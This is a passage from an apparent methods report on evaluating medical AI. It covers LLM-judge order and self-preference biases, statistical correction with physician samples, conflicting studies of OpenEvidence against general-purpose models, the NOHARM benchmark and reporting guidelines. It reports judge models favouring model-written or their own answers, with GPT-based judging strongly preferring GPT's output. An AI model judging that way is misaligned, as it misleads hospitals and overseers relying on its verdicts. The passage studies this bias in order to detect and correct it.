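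Even so, the overall winner stayed the same. Someone who wanted to know only whether the hospital's own summaries were better than the model's would have reached the right answer with either set of ratings. They would have been badly wrong about the margin, since the clinicians preferred the human-written text about 11 times as often as the model's and the judge only twice as often. (One of the five criteria was whether a text seemed human-written, which isn't really a measure of quality. On the other four, the clinicians must still have preferred the human-written text at least 80% of the time.)

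The human-written text led by enough here that the judge's mistakes did not change which side came out ahead. If the clinicians had preferred the human-written text in only 60% of comparisons, a shift of the same size would have put the model ahead.

### The order of the texts and who wrote them

Pakull and colleagues gave every pair to the judges twice, once with the human-written summary first and once with it second. A judge that responds only to the content should give the same verdict both times. The judges reversed their verdicts in 17% to 34% of comparisons. MedGemma matched the clinicians' verdict 54% of the time when the human-written summary came first and 30% when it came second. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 50% and 48%.

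The audit also concludes that every judge favoured model-written text. The statistical test behind this conclusion counts the same reversals that indicate an order effect, so it can't establish a second bias. When the human-written summary moved from first place to second, MedGemma switched to the model's summary in 32% of comparisons and away from it in 2%. A judge that always picked the first text would also switch only towards the model's summary, even if it had no preference about authorship.

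The model's higher share of wins is also ambiguous. A judge that chose at random would give the model half of the wins, so random errors alone will raise a share that starts at 7.4%.

Averaging over the two orders is fairer because it cancels the preference for the text shown first. MedGemma then matched the clinicians 42% of the time. The clinicians nearly always preferred the human-written text, so choosing at random would have matched them in somewhat under half of the comparisons. MedGemma's result is slightly lower than that, which is some evidence that it did favor the model-written text. gpt-oss-120b matched the clinicians 49% of the time, no different from chance, but it improved when its prompt contained examples.

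Other studies have looked for the same preference. In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 all scored a GPT-4-based assistant's replies to patients above clinicians' drafts on completeness, correctness, clarity and empathy. Gemini and Llama come from other developers, so self-preference can't fully explain the scores. The assistant's replies may also have been better on some of these criteria.

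Ferber and colleagues found no preference for AI or human diagnoses when they checked the automated judge that marked their emergency-care system. They compared the judge's marks with a physician's for 37 patients, each with one diagnosis from the AI system and one from a human. However, the judge had agreed with the physician on 96.5% of 200 cases. At that rate, they would disagree on only two or three of the 74 diagnoses, which is far too few to reveal a preference.

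Evaluators can easily correct for order effects by running each comparison in both orders and counting a win only if the verdict is the same, and a tie otherwise. This doubles the cost of judging, which is usually small. Swapping the order doesn't remove a preference for model-written text, because that preference affects both orders equally. To detect it, evaluators need physicians' verdicts on both model-written and human-written answers, so they can check whether the judge passes more bad answers from one source than from the other.

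### Finding errors in patient letters

The choice of judge mattered most in the error-detection task, which comes closest to a safety check. With the detailed rules, Qwen3-235B flagged 90% of the sections in which at least one oncologist had marked a major or critical error, while MedGemma flagged 13%. A version of Qwen3-235B that reasons at length before answering flagged 62%, so the extra reasoning made it a worse safety check, although its flags were more often correct.

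The 90% needs to be read together with the false alarms, since a judge that flagged every section would catch everything. Qwen3-235B with the rules had the lowest overall agreement with the oncologists of any judge on this task (0.52 on a chance-corrected scale, compared with a median of about 0.84), which Pakull and colleagues attribute to a high rate of false alarms.

A hospital could still use this judge to decide which sections a doctor reads first. But if doctors read only the flagged sections, about one in ten serious errors would reach cancer patients. If doctors also read a random sample of the unflagged sections, the hospital would learn whether that rate holds for its own letters.

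### Divergence where the experts agreed

Pooled figures can hide where a judge goes wrong, so Pakull and colleagues also grouped items by how much the clinicians agreed with one another. For the 1-to-5 scores, the judges differed most from the clinicians on the items where the clinicians were unanimous, which ought to be the easiest cases.

The measure they used, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, explains at least part of this. It compares the distribution of the judge's ratings with that of the clinicians' ratings, and runs from 0 when the two are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. If four clinicians all give a summary a 4 and the judge gives it a 5, the divergence is 1. If the clinicians instead give it 2, 3, 4 and 5, the judge's 5 matches one of them and the divergence falls to 0.55, even though the judge is now further from their average.

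The judges' average error in points was slightly smaller on the unanimous items, and on the pairs the judges matched the clinicians much better when more of the clinicians agreed. These results don't support the conclusion that the judges make their biggest mistakes on clear cases. Reporting results by level of agreement, as Elangovan and colleagues did for chest X-rays, is still worthwhile.

### When detailed rules made the judge worse

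Adding the rules from the raters' handbook increased the average scoring error of every individual model, by up to a quarter of a point. Adding example judgments reduced the error for three of the models.

The other formats gave different results. On the pairs, examples improved every model's accuracy, by as much as 14 points, while the rules raised accuracy for some models and lowered it for others. For error detection, the rules raised the catch rate of four models by 7 to 10 points and lowered MedGemma's by about 10. Examples raised one model's catch rate by 17 points and lowered another's by 15. No prompt improved any model's results on all three formats, and the majority vote didn't measurably improve results either.

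Pakull and colleagues suggest that written rules override the meaning a model has already learned for a word like "thorough", while examples refine it. They didn't test this explanation, and it must also account for the success of the Mayo Clinic judge, whose prompt contained a decision tree. One difference is that Collaco and colleagues refined their instructions on trial questions before using them, whereas the Essen rules came from a handbook written for people. Rules may help once someone has checked how the model applies them. A prompt that works for scoring needs a new test before anyone uses it to detect errors.

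### How far the Essen results apply

All six judges were open-weight models, several of them from 2025. Newer or closed models may well do better, but there is little reason to assume that closed models avoid these problems. Williams and colleagues found that judges including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.1 Opus matched Rwandan clinicians on only a minority of criteria.

The texts and raters all came from one German hospital, where clinicians may have their own standards for a good summary. The audit had only 35 pairs of discharge summaries, so the interval for changed winners is more than 30 points wide. Each format used different texts, so the audit can't separate the difficulty of comparing pairs from the difficulty of judging discharge summaries.

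In the Mayo Clinic study, replacing the physicians with the automated judge barely changed the share of exchanges rated as properly handled, because the judge wrongly passed about as many exchanges as it wrongly failed. Collaco and colleagues conclude that, within a clearly defined framework, a judge can approximate physicians' assessment without making a system look systematically better or worse. Their result supports this conclusion for the overall success rate, but not for finding individual failures.

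### Different winners in Beijing

Physicians and AI judges ranked different models first in a comparison by Beijing Friendship Hospital and several partner hospitals, according to Beijing Daily's *首次大模型医学诊断能力测评在京完成* (2026). The hospitals gave five general-purpose models anonymised real cases from seven departments, including cardiology, ophthalmology, neurology and oncology. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Qwen-Max, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, all since surpassed. More than 400 physicians scored the answers without knowing which model had written them, and AI judges scored them too.

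Li Jian, an interventional radiologist on the research team, told the newspaper that the AI judges recognise only one standard answer, while real cases often have several. For a patient with chest pain, a cardiologist might look for coronary disease first, a lung specialist might consider a clot in the lung, and an emergency doctor would immediately do an ECG to rule out a heart attack. Li considers all three reasonable within their own specialties, but a judge with a single reference answer would mark two of them down.

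That explanation is plausible, but a different winner alone doesn't establish it. Beijing Daily names neither winner and gives no scores, so readers cannot tell whether the top models were nearly tied. If they were, a few ratings could have decided first place. The physicians' ratings also differed by seniority and region, so another panel might have chosen another winner.

The researchers could easily check this by repeatedly splitting the 400 physicians into two random halves and counting how often the halves pick different winners. If that happens in 40% of the splits, the AI judges' choice is unremarkable. If the halves almost always agree, the AI judges are measuring something different from what the physicians value, and a hospital that relied on the AI judges would probably have bought the wrong model.

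### Correcting the judge with a physician sample

An evaluator can still use a judge that fails the substitution test by correcting its score with a method called prediction-powered inference. Physicians rate a random sample of the answers, and the evaluator uses the difference between their ratings and the judge's to adjust the judge's score on the full set.

Suppose a judge accepts 82% of a model's 5,000 answers. Physicians rate 200 of them, chosen at random:

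| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians accept | 144 (72%) | 4 (2%) | 148 (74%) |
| Physicians reject | 20 (10%) | 32 (16%) | 52 (26%) |
| Total | 164 (82%) | 36 (18%) | 200 |

The corrected rate is

judge's rate on all answers + (physicians' rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

or 82 + (74 − 82) = 74%. In this example the judge's rate happens to be the same in the sample as in the full set. Usually the two differ a little by chance, and the formula allows for that.

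The uncertainty has two parts, one from the small physician sample and one from the large automated one:

95% margin = 1.96 × √(s²/n + t²/N)

Here n is the number of answers that physicians rated (200), and N is the number that the judge rated (5,000). The variance of the judge's verdicts is t² = 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.148, and s² is the variance of the differences between the two ratings. Each difference is −1 if only the judge accepts the answer, +1 if only the physicians do, and 0 if they agree, so s² = 0.10 + 0.02 − (0.02 − 0.10)² = 0.114. The margin is then 4.8 points.

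| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 5,000 answers | 82% | ±1.1 points |
| Physicians alone, 200 answers | 74% | ±6.1 points |
| Judge corrected with the physician sample | 74% | ±4.8 points |

The automated judge's estimate has the narrowest margin of error but is the furthest from the score physicians would give. That margin accounts only for chance variation in which answers were graded, so grading 50,000 answers would narrow it further without reducing the eight-point error.

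Without the judge, physicians would have to rate about 320 answers instead of 200 to reach a margin of 4.8 points. At ten minutes per answer, the judge saves them about 20 hours. That is useful, but much less than one might expect from 5,000 automated ratings, because nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the physician sample.

The saving disappears if the judge is poor. Suppose it still accepts 82%, but now accepts 18% of the answers against the physicians' verdict and rejects 10% against it. The correction is again eight points, but the margin grows to 7.3 points, which is worse than ignoring the judge. A weighted version of the formula avoids this:

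corrected rate = physicians' rate on the sample + w × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the sample)

With w = 1 it is the same as before, and with w = 0 it ignores the judge. For the poor judge, the best weight is about 0.2, which gives a margin of 6.0 points, barely better than using physicians alone.

The method doesn't assume that the judge is accurate, or even unbiased. It does need several other things to be true:

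- The answers that physicians rate must be a random sample of those that the judge graded, not just the ones it flagged. An evaluator who deliberately includes more of some answers has to weight them accordingly.
- The judge's model, prompt and settings must stay the same throughout, and nobody should have tuned the prompt on these 200 answers.
- The answers must be independent, or the margin has to allow for groups of answers to the same question.
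- There must be enough disagreements for the margin to be reliable. The example has 24. A sample of 200 with only one or two dangerous answers is too small for this formula.
- The physicians' verdicts must be the right standard, because the corrected rate will include any mistake they share.

### When a bias reverses a ranking

Correcting one model's score isn't enough to compare it with another's. What matters then is whether the judge makes the same mistakes with both.

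Let p be the share of a model's answers that physicians would accept, g the share of those good answers that the judge accepts, and b the share of the bad answers that it also accepts. Then

judge's rate = pg + (1 − p)b

Suppose the judge accepts a fraction g of good answers and a fraction b of bad ones. If g and b are the same for two models, the gap between their scores is (g − b) times the true gap. The judge makes the gap smaller, but the better model stays ahead as long as g is greater than b.

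In this example, physicians would accept 80% of model A's answers and 74% of model B's, and the judge accepts 95% of the good answers from both:

| | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 80% | 74% | A by 6 points |
| Judge accepts 30% of the bad answers from both models | 82% | 78% | A by 4 points |
| Judge accepts 30% of A's bad answers and 60% of B's | 82% | 86% | B by 4 points |

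In the second row, the judge is equally biased toward A and B, so both scores are too high, but A still leads. In the third row, the judge is more lenient with B, perhaps because B writes longer and more confident answers, and the ranking reverses. B overtakes A once the judge accepts more than 45% of B's bad answers, which is less than the rate in this row.

Pakull and colleagues argue that a judge with a known bias may still rank versions of a model consistently if the evaluation stays fixed. This is reasonable when the versions write in similar styles. Changes to the scoring also often move every model's score in the same direction. For example, splitting rubric criteria lowered six models' scores without changing their order. The assumption is riskier if the new version has also learned to write in a style that the judge scores more highly.

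The same concern applies to comparisons between two ways of using one model. *AI Consilium* tested eight models, each with free-form and structured responses, and its automated judge graded 3,040 final reports. The structured reports had higher average scores for seven of the eight models, with the clearest advantage in patient management (2.740 compared with 2.436). The structure may well have improved the advice, but a judge biased toward headings and ordered lists would produce a similar gap. Physician ratings of both formats could separate the two explanations, and *AI Consilium* acknowledges that automated evaluation still needs physician ratings and checks for judge bias.

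Correcting for a differential bias requires a physician-graded sample of each model's answers. A single pooled correction would lower both A and B by seven points and leave B in front. With separate samples, the corrected scores return to 80% for A and 74% for B.

Those samples need to be larger than for a single score, because the comparison includes the uncertainty of both corrections. If the judge grades 5,000 answers from each model and physicians rate a separate random sample of 200 from each, A's corrected lead is 6 points with a margin of error of 7.5, so B could still be the better model. If physicians rate 400 from each, the margin falls to 5.4 points, just enough to conclude that A is ahead.

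## Comparing a specialised medical model with a general one

A judge that treats two models differently can rank the worse one first. The risk is greater when one is a specialised medical product and the other a general-purpose model, because their answers tend to differ in length, layout and use of citations. Two studies from June 2026, both using blinded physicians, show how hard the comparison is. In one, three general-purpose models did better than the specialised products OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. In the other, OpenEvidence did better than general-purpose models from the same three developers.

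### What the comparison measures

The companies behind OpenEvidence and UpToDate don't publish their products' architectures, base models or training methods, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. A specialised product may therefore be built on a general-purpose model. Testing such a product measures all its parts together, including its search system, hidden instructions and page layout, so it can't show whether medical training helped.

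Clinical tools usually look up guidelines, research papers or expert summaries before they answer (retrieval-augmented generation). They can still pick the wrong reference, according to Eric Oermann of NYU Langone Health in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026). General-purpose models can search the web too, and the researchers turned this on in both June studies, so the studies partly compared two kinds of search. Web search may also find published benchmark questions and answers, which would raise a model's score even if it had never trained on them.

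Citations need a separate check. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined all 4,979 references that OpenEvidence gave in response to 150 prompts and found no confirmed fabrications. They did not test whether the references support OpenEvidence's claims, which matters more to a doctor who relies on the answer.

Products also change quickly, and OpenEvidence gives no version number for the system that researchers test, so nobody can be sure of repeating a test on the same version. TechTarget later reported the company's results for a newer model, which answered all 660 MedQA questions correctly. Three general-purpose models scored between 99.1% and 99.7%. At most six questions separated the four systems, so MedQA can no longer rank them.

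### The Nature Medicine study

Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), from NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin, published *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* on June 12. Oermann was the senior author. The study had three stages:

- For 500 MedQA questions, GPT-4.1 extracted each system's chosen option and compared it with the key. A text-matching program did the same, and the researchers settled any differences by hand.
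- For 500 single-turn HealthBench items, three LLM judges applied the rubrics and the majority verdict counted. The judges were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which were also the three general-purpose models in the test.
- For 100 real queries, which clinicians had sent to NYU Langone's private version of GPT, 12 US physicians rated the answers without knowing which system wrote them. Three physicians rated each answer from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity.

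The physician stage also included Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results. The scores for the automated stages come from TechTarget, and the physicians' ratings from the *Peer Review File* that the journal published with the article:

| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Physicians' average (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
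| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general-purpose models came out ahead in both the automated and physician stages. The five systems included in both MedQA and the physician review ranked in the same order, and their HealthBench order differed only in that GPT and Gemini were swapped.

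They agreed much less about the size of the gaps. Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500 on MedQA, a gap that could easily be due to chance, but by 14 points on HealthBench. GPT led Gemini by almost nine points on HealthBench. GPT's developer created that benchmark, and GPT was one of the models that scored the answers. The physicians did not give GPT a similar lead, and they found no significant differences among the three general-purpose models.

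UpToDate refused 19% of the queries, so its average depends on how refusals are scored. A refusal is still a problem for a doctor, but a different one from a bad answer. If every refusal got the lowest mark on all four dimensions, UpToDate's remaining answers averaged about 3.68, as good as those of the general-purpose models.

OpenEvidence scored lowest on clarity, at 2.84, and Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. The physicians' comments only partly support this. The researchers sorted the comments on low-scoring answers and counted four factual errors for OpenEvidence, about as many as for GPT and Claude, which had three each. But they also counted 12 omissions of safety-critical information for OpenEvidence, compared with two to four for each general-purpose model. Such omissions are more than a problem of style, though the counts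 are only a rough guide because comments were optional.

The physicians' flags for harmful or invented content did not differ significantly between systems. With 100 queries, that is weak evidence that the systems are equally safe.

### What 1,800 ratings are worth

The physician stage produced 1,800 ratings (100 queries × 6 systems × 3 physicians), but these are not 1,800 independent observations. Only 300 of them concern any one system, and they come in groups of three about the same answer. If an answer omits an important test, all three physicians may mark it down, so the second and third ratings add less information than ratings of new answers would. If each group has m ratings, and ratings in the same group have a correlation of ρ, then N ratings are worth about

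N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The physicians' agreement on individual answers was only 0.10 to 0.20 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Taking this as a rough estimate of ρ, the 300 ratings are worth 214 to 250. The loss is small because the physicians agreed so little. Had they agreed perfectly, 300 ratings would have been worth 100.

The ratings are also not independent, because each physician gave about 150 of them. If a physician likes how GPT lays out an answer, that could affect all 150, and more ratings from the same 12 people wouldn't average it out. That all 12 physicians ranked the general-purpose models above the clinical tools is therefore more informative than the number of ratings. If each had been equally likely to favour either group, the chance of this would have been 1 in 4,096.

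The 12 physicians all rated answers to the same 100 queries. If those queries happened to suit general-purpose models, all 12 could agree even though the result wouldn't hold for other queries. More physicians would give better evidence of what other doctors prefer, but testing whether the result holds for other questions would take more queries.

A hard query lowers every system's score, so comparing answers to the same query removes much of the effect of difficulty.

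### Objections that could change the ranking

The original manuscript had only the MedQA and HealthBench stages, with GPT-4.1 as the sole HealthBench judge. One referee objected that OpenAI had made the benchmark, the judge and one of the leading models. The public questions might also have been in the models' training data. Vishwanath and colleagues responded by adding the physician stage and the three-judge panel. They later agreed with the referee that the physician stage should be the main evidence.

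OpenEvidence made similar criticisms after publication. Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, quotes the company's complaint that one of its answers scored 20% lower on HealthBench because it lacked a specific email header. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer at UpToDate's owner, told Palmer that LLM judges "tend to reward family resemblance".

These are good reasons to distrust the 25-point gap between GPT and OpenEvidence on HealthBench. They can't explain the results of the physician stage, which used private queries and human raters. Kucharski also points out that OpenEvidence had advertised a perfect score on the US licensing exam in 2025. That is awkward for the company but doesn't make its objection less valid.

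Unequal access is harder to dismiss because it affected every stage. The researchers typed each question into the clinical tools' websites but sent them to the general-purpose models through an API, a direct connection for software. A website can add hidden instructions or cut an answer short. Vishwanath and colleagues replied that the clinical companies offered no public API, while hospitals often use general-purpose models through one. That defence is reasonable for a hospital choosing between those two options, but weaker for a doctor using a general-purpose chatbot's website, which may also have hidden instructions.

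The versions tested also differed in age. The clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate, answered the public benchmark questions between September and November 2025, while the general-purpose models answered them in February 2026. The researchers queried the clinical tools again in February for the physician stage, so this gap mainly affects the automated scores.

A referee also suggested matching the length or format of the answers. The researchers declined because layout and length are part of each product and affect how useful it is. That choice suits a comparison of products, but it weakens any claim about medical knowledge. If OpenEvidence's average weights the four dimensions equally, its scores on the three other than clarity averaged about 3.37. Raising its clarity score to that level would close about half of the gap to Claude, so presentation alone probably doesn't explain the ranking.

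### Objections about how far it applies

The 100 queries came from clinicians who had chosen to ask GPT, and doctors may take different questions to different tools. OpenEvidence complained that the researchers had not explained how they selected the queries. UpToDate called the sample limited and non-reproducible in a statement to Spichak for *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026). The researchers published their rating scale and some example questions, but not the full set. The ranking may therefore be right for NYU's queries but wrong for another hospital's.

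Two outside experts, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT and the physician Adam Rodman, found the physician review the most convincing part of the study. Ghassemi added that such ratings would favour the general-purpose models because they write more fluently.

OpenEvidence also demanded a retraction over what it called an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said that the NYU researchers had asked for API access to power a competing in-house product, and that the paper appeared after OpenEvidence refused. Oermann told Spichak that the authors had disclosed their interests as the journal and their institution required. The physicians didn't know which system they were rating, but a conflict could still have influenced earlier choices, such as which queries to include. Publishing all the queries would address that concern better than assurances from either side.

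### A second study with the opposite result

Palmer reports that three days after the article appeared, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. Each physician received questions from their own specialty. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all accessed through APIs.

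The main result was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons that a system won minus the percentage it lost. The figures for accuracy were:

| Comparisons included | OpenEvidence | Claude | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, citations hidden | +24.7 | −1.5 | −2.1 | −21.1 |
| Citations shown | +35.7 | −11.2 | −9.3 | −15.3 |
| System's own answer was longer | +35.9 | +7.1 | +6.1 | +2.1 |
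| System's own answer was shorter | +17.2 | −20.9 | −25.5 | −23.2 |
| Raters with an OpenEvidence account | +33.8 | −5.8 | −4.4 | −21.4 |
| Raters without one | +22.6 | −3.6 | −4.6 | −16.2 |
| HealthBench questions | +14.1 | −9.1 | −2.9 | −8.0 |

Answer length mattered. GPT's answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons, and its deficit disappeared when its answer was longer. But OpenEvidence led even when its answers were shorter, and it also led among physicians without an OpenEvidence account.

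Some of the ratings probably reflect a general impression of the answer. In the main analysis, OpenEvidence had its largest lead, 38.8 points, on the quality of its sources, although the physicians couldn't see any citations. They may have reacted to guidelines named in the text, or assumed that a better answer had better sources.

OpenEvidence supplied the study's questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. However, none of the authors worked for the company. They specified the statistical analysis in advance, and the statistician didn't know which system was which. They also published all the questions, answers and ratings from OpenEvidence's platform, so critics can check the result in a way they can't with the NYU study. OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy was almost unchanged, at 24.6 points, when the analysis treated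 physicians rather than questions as the independent units.

In each study, the questions came from users of one kind of system, and that kind of system performed better. Oermann told Palmer that NYU's doctors tended to write short queries and that the queries in the OpenEvidence study were far longer. But the 20 sample questions that Feng and colleagues print are all one sentence or shorter, such as "Management of pelvic inflammatory disease".

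Both studies also used HealthBench questions, so the source of the questions can't be the whole explanation. On these questions, OpenEvidence was far behind at NYU, where LLM judges applied a rubric, but ahead when physicians compared answers directly. Using LLM judges instead of physicians doesn't fully explain the reversal either. Feng and colleagues gave three LLM judges the same pairs from OpenEvidence's platform and the same rating questions as the physicians, and the judges generally agreed with the physicians about the best system. The judges' full rankings matched the physicians' much less closely, with correlations of 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT, which strongly favoured its own answers.

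The remaining possible causes are the rubric, the newer versions and the different access to OpenEvidence. Researchers could separate them by scoring the stored answers from both studies with both methods.

### NOHARM

Neither June study measured potential harm in much detail. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this, built from 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for written advice. For each case, three physicians rated a list of possible actions (about 42 on average) from 1 to 9. Omitting an action that all three rated 9, or recommending one that all three rated 1, counts as a severe error. An LLM judge matches each system's advice to the list. It agreed with physicians (kappa 0.80) about as well as they agreed with one another (0.78).

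In the original version from December 2025, a specialised system beat the best general-purpose model by a very narrow margin, as a referee noted in the *Peer Review File*. The July 2026 update shows a much larger difference. Four clinical tools, from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health, made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general-purpose models. Doing nothing would have been a severe error in 37% of cases. The differences among the four clinical tools were not statistically significant.

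Across all systems, omissions caused more than 80% of the severe errors. The benchmark therefore rewards thorough advice, and the judge often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. A prompt asking for completeness helped the general-purpose models and hurt the clinical tools, but the clinical tools led as a group with or without it. A penalty for long answers barely changed the ranking.

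The test has 1,100 tasks, made up of 100 cases and ten variants of each with details changed. Wu and colleagues report correlations of 0.5 to 0.85 between tasks from the same case, so by the formula above, the 1,100 tasks provide only about as much information as 116 to 183 independent ones. Their confidence intervals account for this by treating each case, not each task, as the unit of analysis.

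Access affected which products appear in the results. The four companies provided APIs, but UpToDate is absent, so the results may not apply to clinical tools whose makers are more reluctant to allow testing. The researchers had earlier typed the 100 cases into several clinical products by hand and shared the results with the companies. The companies could therefore have seen the questions, though 70% of the cases and their scoring lists remained unpublished. Scores on the published and unpublished cases were very similar, which is some evidence against memorised answers but doesn't rule out tuning to this kind of case.

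Every product that the researchers tested both manually and through the API scored lower in manual testing. The tests took place on different dates, so product updates may explain part of the gap. The gap is still some evidence that the NYU researchers put the clinical tools at a disadvantage by testing them through websites.

Financial interests are a less obvious explanation for this result. Several authors report consulting or research roles at Google or Google DeepMind, which would give them more reason to favour a general-purpose model than a clinical tool.

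### A vendor's study and an earlier test of medical training

*Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, 2025) describes a comparison run by John Snow Labs, which sells medical language models. Doctors compared answers from the company's models and GPT-4o, now long surpassed, without knowing which model had written each one. They preferred the company's small model 45% to 92% more often than GPT-4o on factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness. On open-ended medical questions, the systems performed about equally.

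For CLEVER, doctors wrote 500 new cases to avoid contamination, and at least two other physicians reviewed each one. But the company that trained the models also chose the tasks and decided what to measure. Making conciseness one of three criteria could favour a model trained to write briefly. Blinding the reviewers can't correct for these choices, so the result is stronger evidence that a small model can do well on selected tasks than that it is better overall.

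Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, had isolated the effect of medical training more directly. They compared medical models with the general-purpose models from which developers had built them, on material that was unlikely to be in the medical training data. The results for two pairs were:

| Test | Llama 3-8B | OpenBioLLM-8B (medical) | Llama 3-70B | OpenBioLLM-70B (medical) |
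|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* cases | 64.3% | 30.0% | 74.6% | 74.1% |
| *JAMA* cases | 57.1% | 17.9% | 65.0% | 66.4% |
| Noticing that a long record lacks the answer | 56.3% | 1.6% | 91.7% | 62.9% |

Extra medical training made almost no difference to the larger model's diagnoses, and both medical models were much worse at recognising missing information. One possible reason is that a model can lose general abilities when it trains on a narrow set of texts. However, on the *New England Journal* cases, Med42-70B scored 56.5%, 13 points above Llama 2-70B, and an early model from John Snow Labs roughly tied with its general-purpose counterpart.

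These models are old, and their results are weak evidence about current products that rely on search. Dorfner and colleagues suggested that retrieval might work better than extra training. Their design is still useful because comparing a medical model with the general model it was built from shows what specialisation added. Outsiders can't make this comparison for a commercial product whose base model is secret.

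### Designing a fair comparison

A hospital that wants to compare a specialised product with a general-purpose model should collect questions from its own clinicians, whichever tool they normally use. If it adds questions from either product's users, it should report those results separately. It should also not enter the questions into any product before the test.

Evaluators should test all systems in the same week and through the same kind of access. If one product is available only through a website, they can use websites for all systems, or test the general-purpose model through both a website and an API to see how much access affects the answers. They should save every answer with its date and settings. To find out whether a clinical tool's advantage comes from its document library, they could also give the general-purpose model the same documents, if the licence allows.

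Giving every system the same prompt can be unfair, as NOHARM's request for completeness showed. It makes sense to test each system with its normal settings and again with a common word limit. If a different system scores highest with the limit, length or presentation is probably the reason. Physicians can first compare the answers in plain text with the citations hidden, because citations could reveal which product wrote each answer. They can then check whether the cited sources support the most important claims.

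A blinded panel of physicians from the relevant specialty should compare the answers in pairs, and the evaluators should combine the panel's ratings into one verdict per question. If w is the share of questions that system A wins, l the share it loses, and n the number of questions, the margin of error for A's lead is

1.96 × √((w + l − (w − l)²) ÷ n)

Suppose model A wins 90 of 200 questions, loses 60 and ties 50. Its lead is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12. If three physicians rated every question, counting their ratings as 600 separate questions would shrink the margin to about 7 points and make the lead look far more certain than it is.

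Before anyone sees the answers, the evaluators should write down the main outcome, the number of questions, how they will treat refusals and how large a lead would matter. They should decide about refusals in advance because that choice could have moved UpToDate from last place to level with the leaders.

Finally, people with no stake in either product should choose the questions, recruit the physicians and analyse the results. Companies can still influence who does this work. OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, told Palmer that the company would grant API access "case by case" and expected to advise researchers on their methods. Such advice can prevent mistakes, but a company that picks its evaluators can avoid those it expects to be critical. A hospital can prevent this by requiring the vendor, as a condition of purchase, to allow independent testing and give up any right to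 block publication.

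## Reporting the result and deciding what it justifies

Suppose a company tells a hospital that its product "scored 82% on a physician-validated benchmark". The hospital can't tell which release of the benchmark the company used, or whether the physicians checked the questions, the reference answers or the automated judge. It also can't repeat the test. These details would fit on a page or two, but many published studies leave them out.

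### What a reader needs in order to check a result

Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, set out a checklist of 19 main items, divided into 50 subitems. It extends TRIPOD, a reporting standard for medical prediction models that dates from 2015. Some items apply only to certain kinds of study. These matter most for a benchmark result:

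| What to report | TRIPOD-LLM item |
|---|---|
| Intended use, users and degree of human oversight | 3b, 19d |
| Sources of the test data, with the oldest and newest dates | 5a, 5c |
| Model name, version and last date of training | 6a |
| Date of the test, for closed models | 7c |
| Prompts, and settings such as temperature, which controls randomness | 6c, 9a |
| How well the automated score matches human ratings | 7b |
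| Assessors' qualifications, instructions and agreement | 7d |
| Characteristics of any model that labelled data | 8c |
| Funding, the funder's role and conflicts of interest | 14a, 14b |

The checklist has gaps for studies that use an LLM judge. Researchers could complete it without reporting the benchmark's version number, the judge's agreement with physicians on each criterion, a confidence interval for any score, or the number of serious errors the judge missed. A careful write-up should include all of these, along with the judge's version, prompt, settings and number of runs.

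Gallifant and colleagues point out that the checklist is not a tool for appraising quality. A study could report every item and still rest on one physician's ratings of nine hand-picked answers, although complete reporting lets a reader notice this.

Many studies omit basic details about how they used the model. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, reviewed 246 radiology studies published between the end of November 2022 and December 2024. All named the model, but only 27.6% gave its exact version, 35.8% the date of access and 41.1% the full prompts. Of the 47 studies that compared a model with human readers, 20 reported whether the readers were blinded. *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Rehabilitation*, a review of 43 studies, found that 33 gave an exact model or version, but only 12 gave a full prompt and only five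 gave generation settings.

In the radiology studies, reporting did not improve after TRIPOD-LLM first appeared online in July 2024. The share of studies that reported full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%. This is weak evidence about whether the checklist works, because the review covers only five months after the checklist appeared. Many of those researchers had probably finished their studies before they could have read it.

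### Checking the benchmark itself

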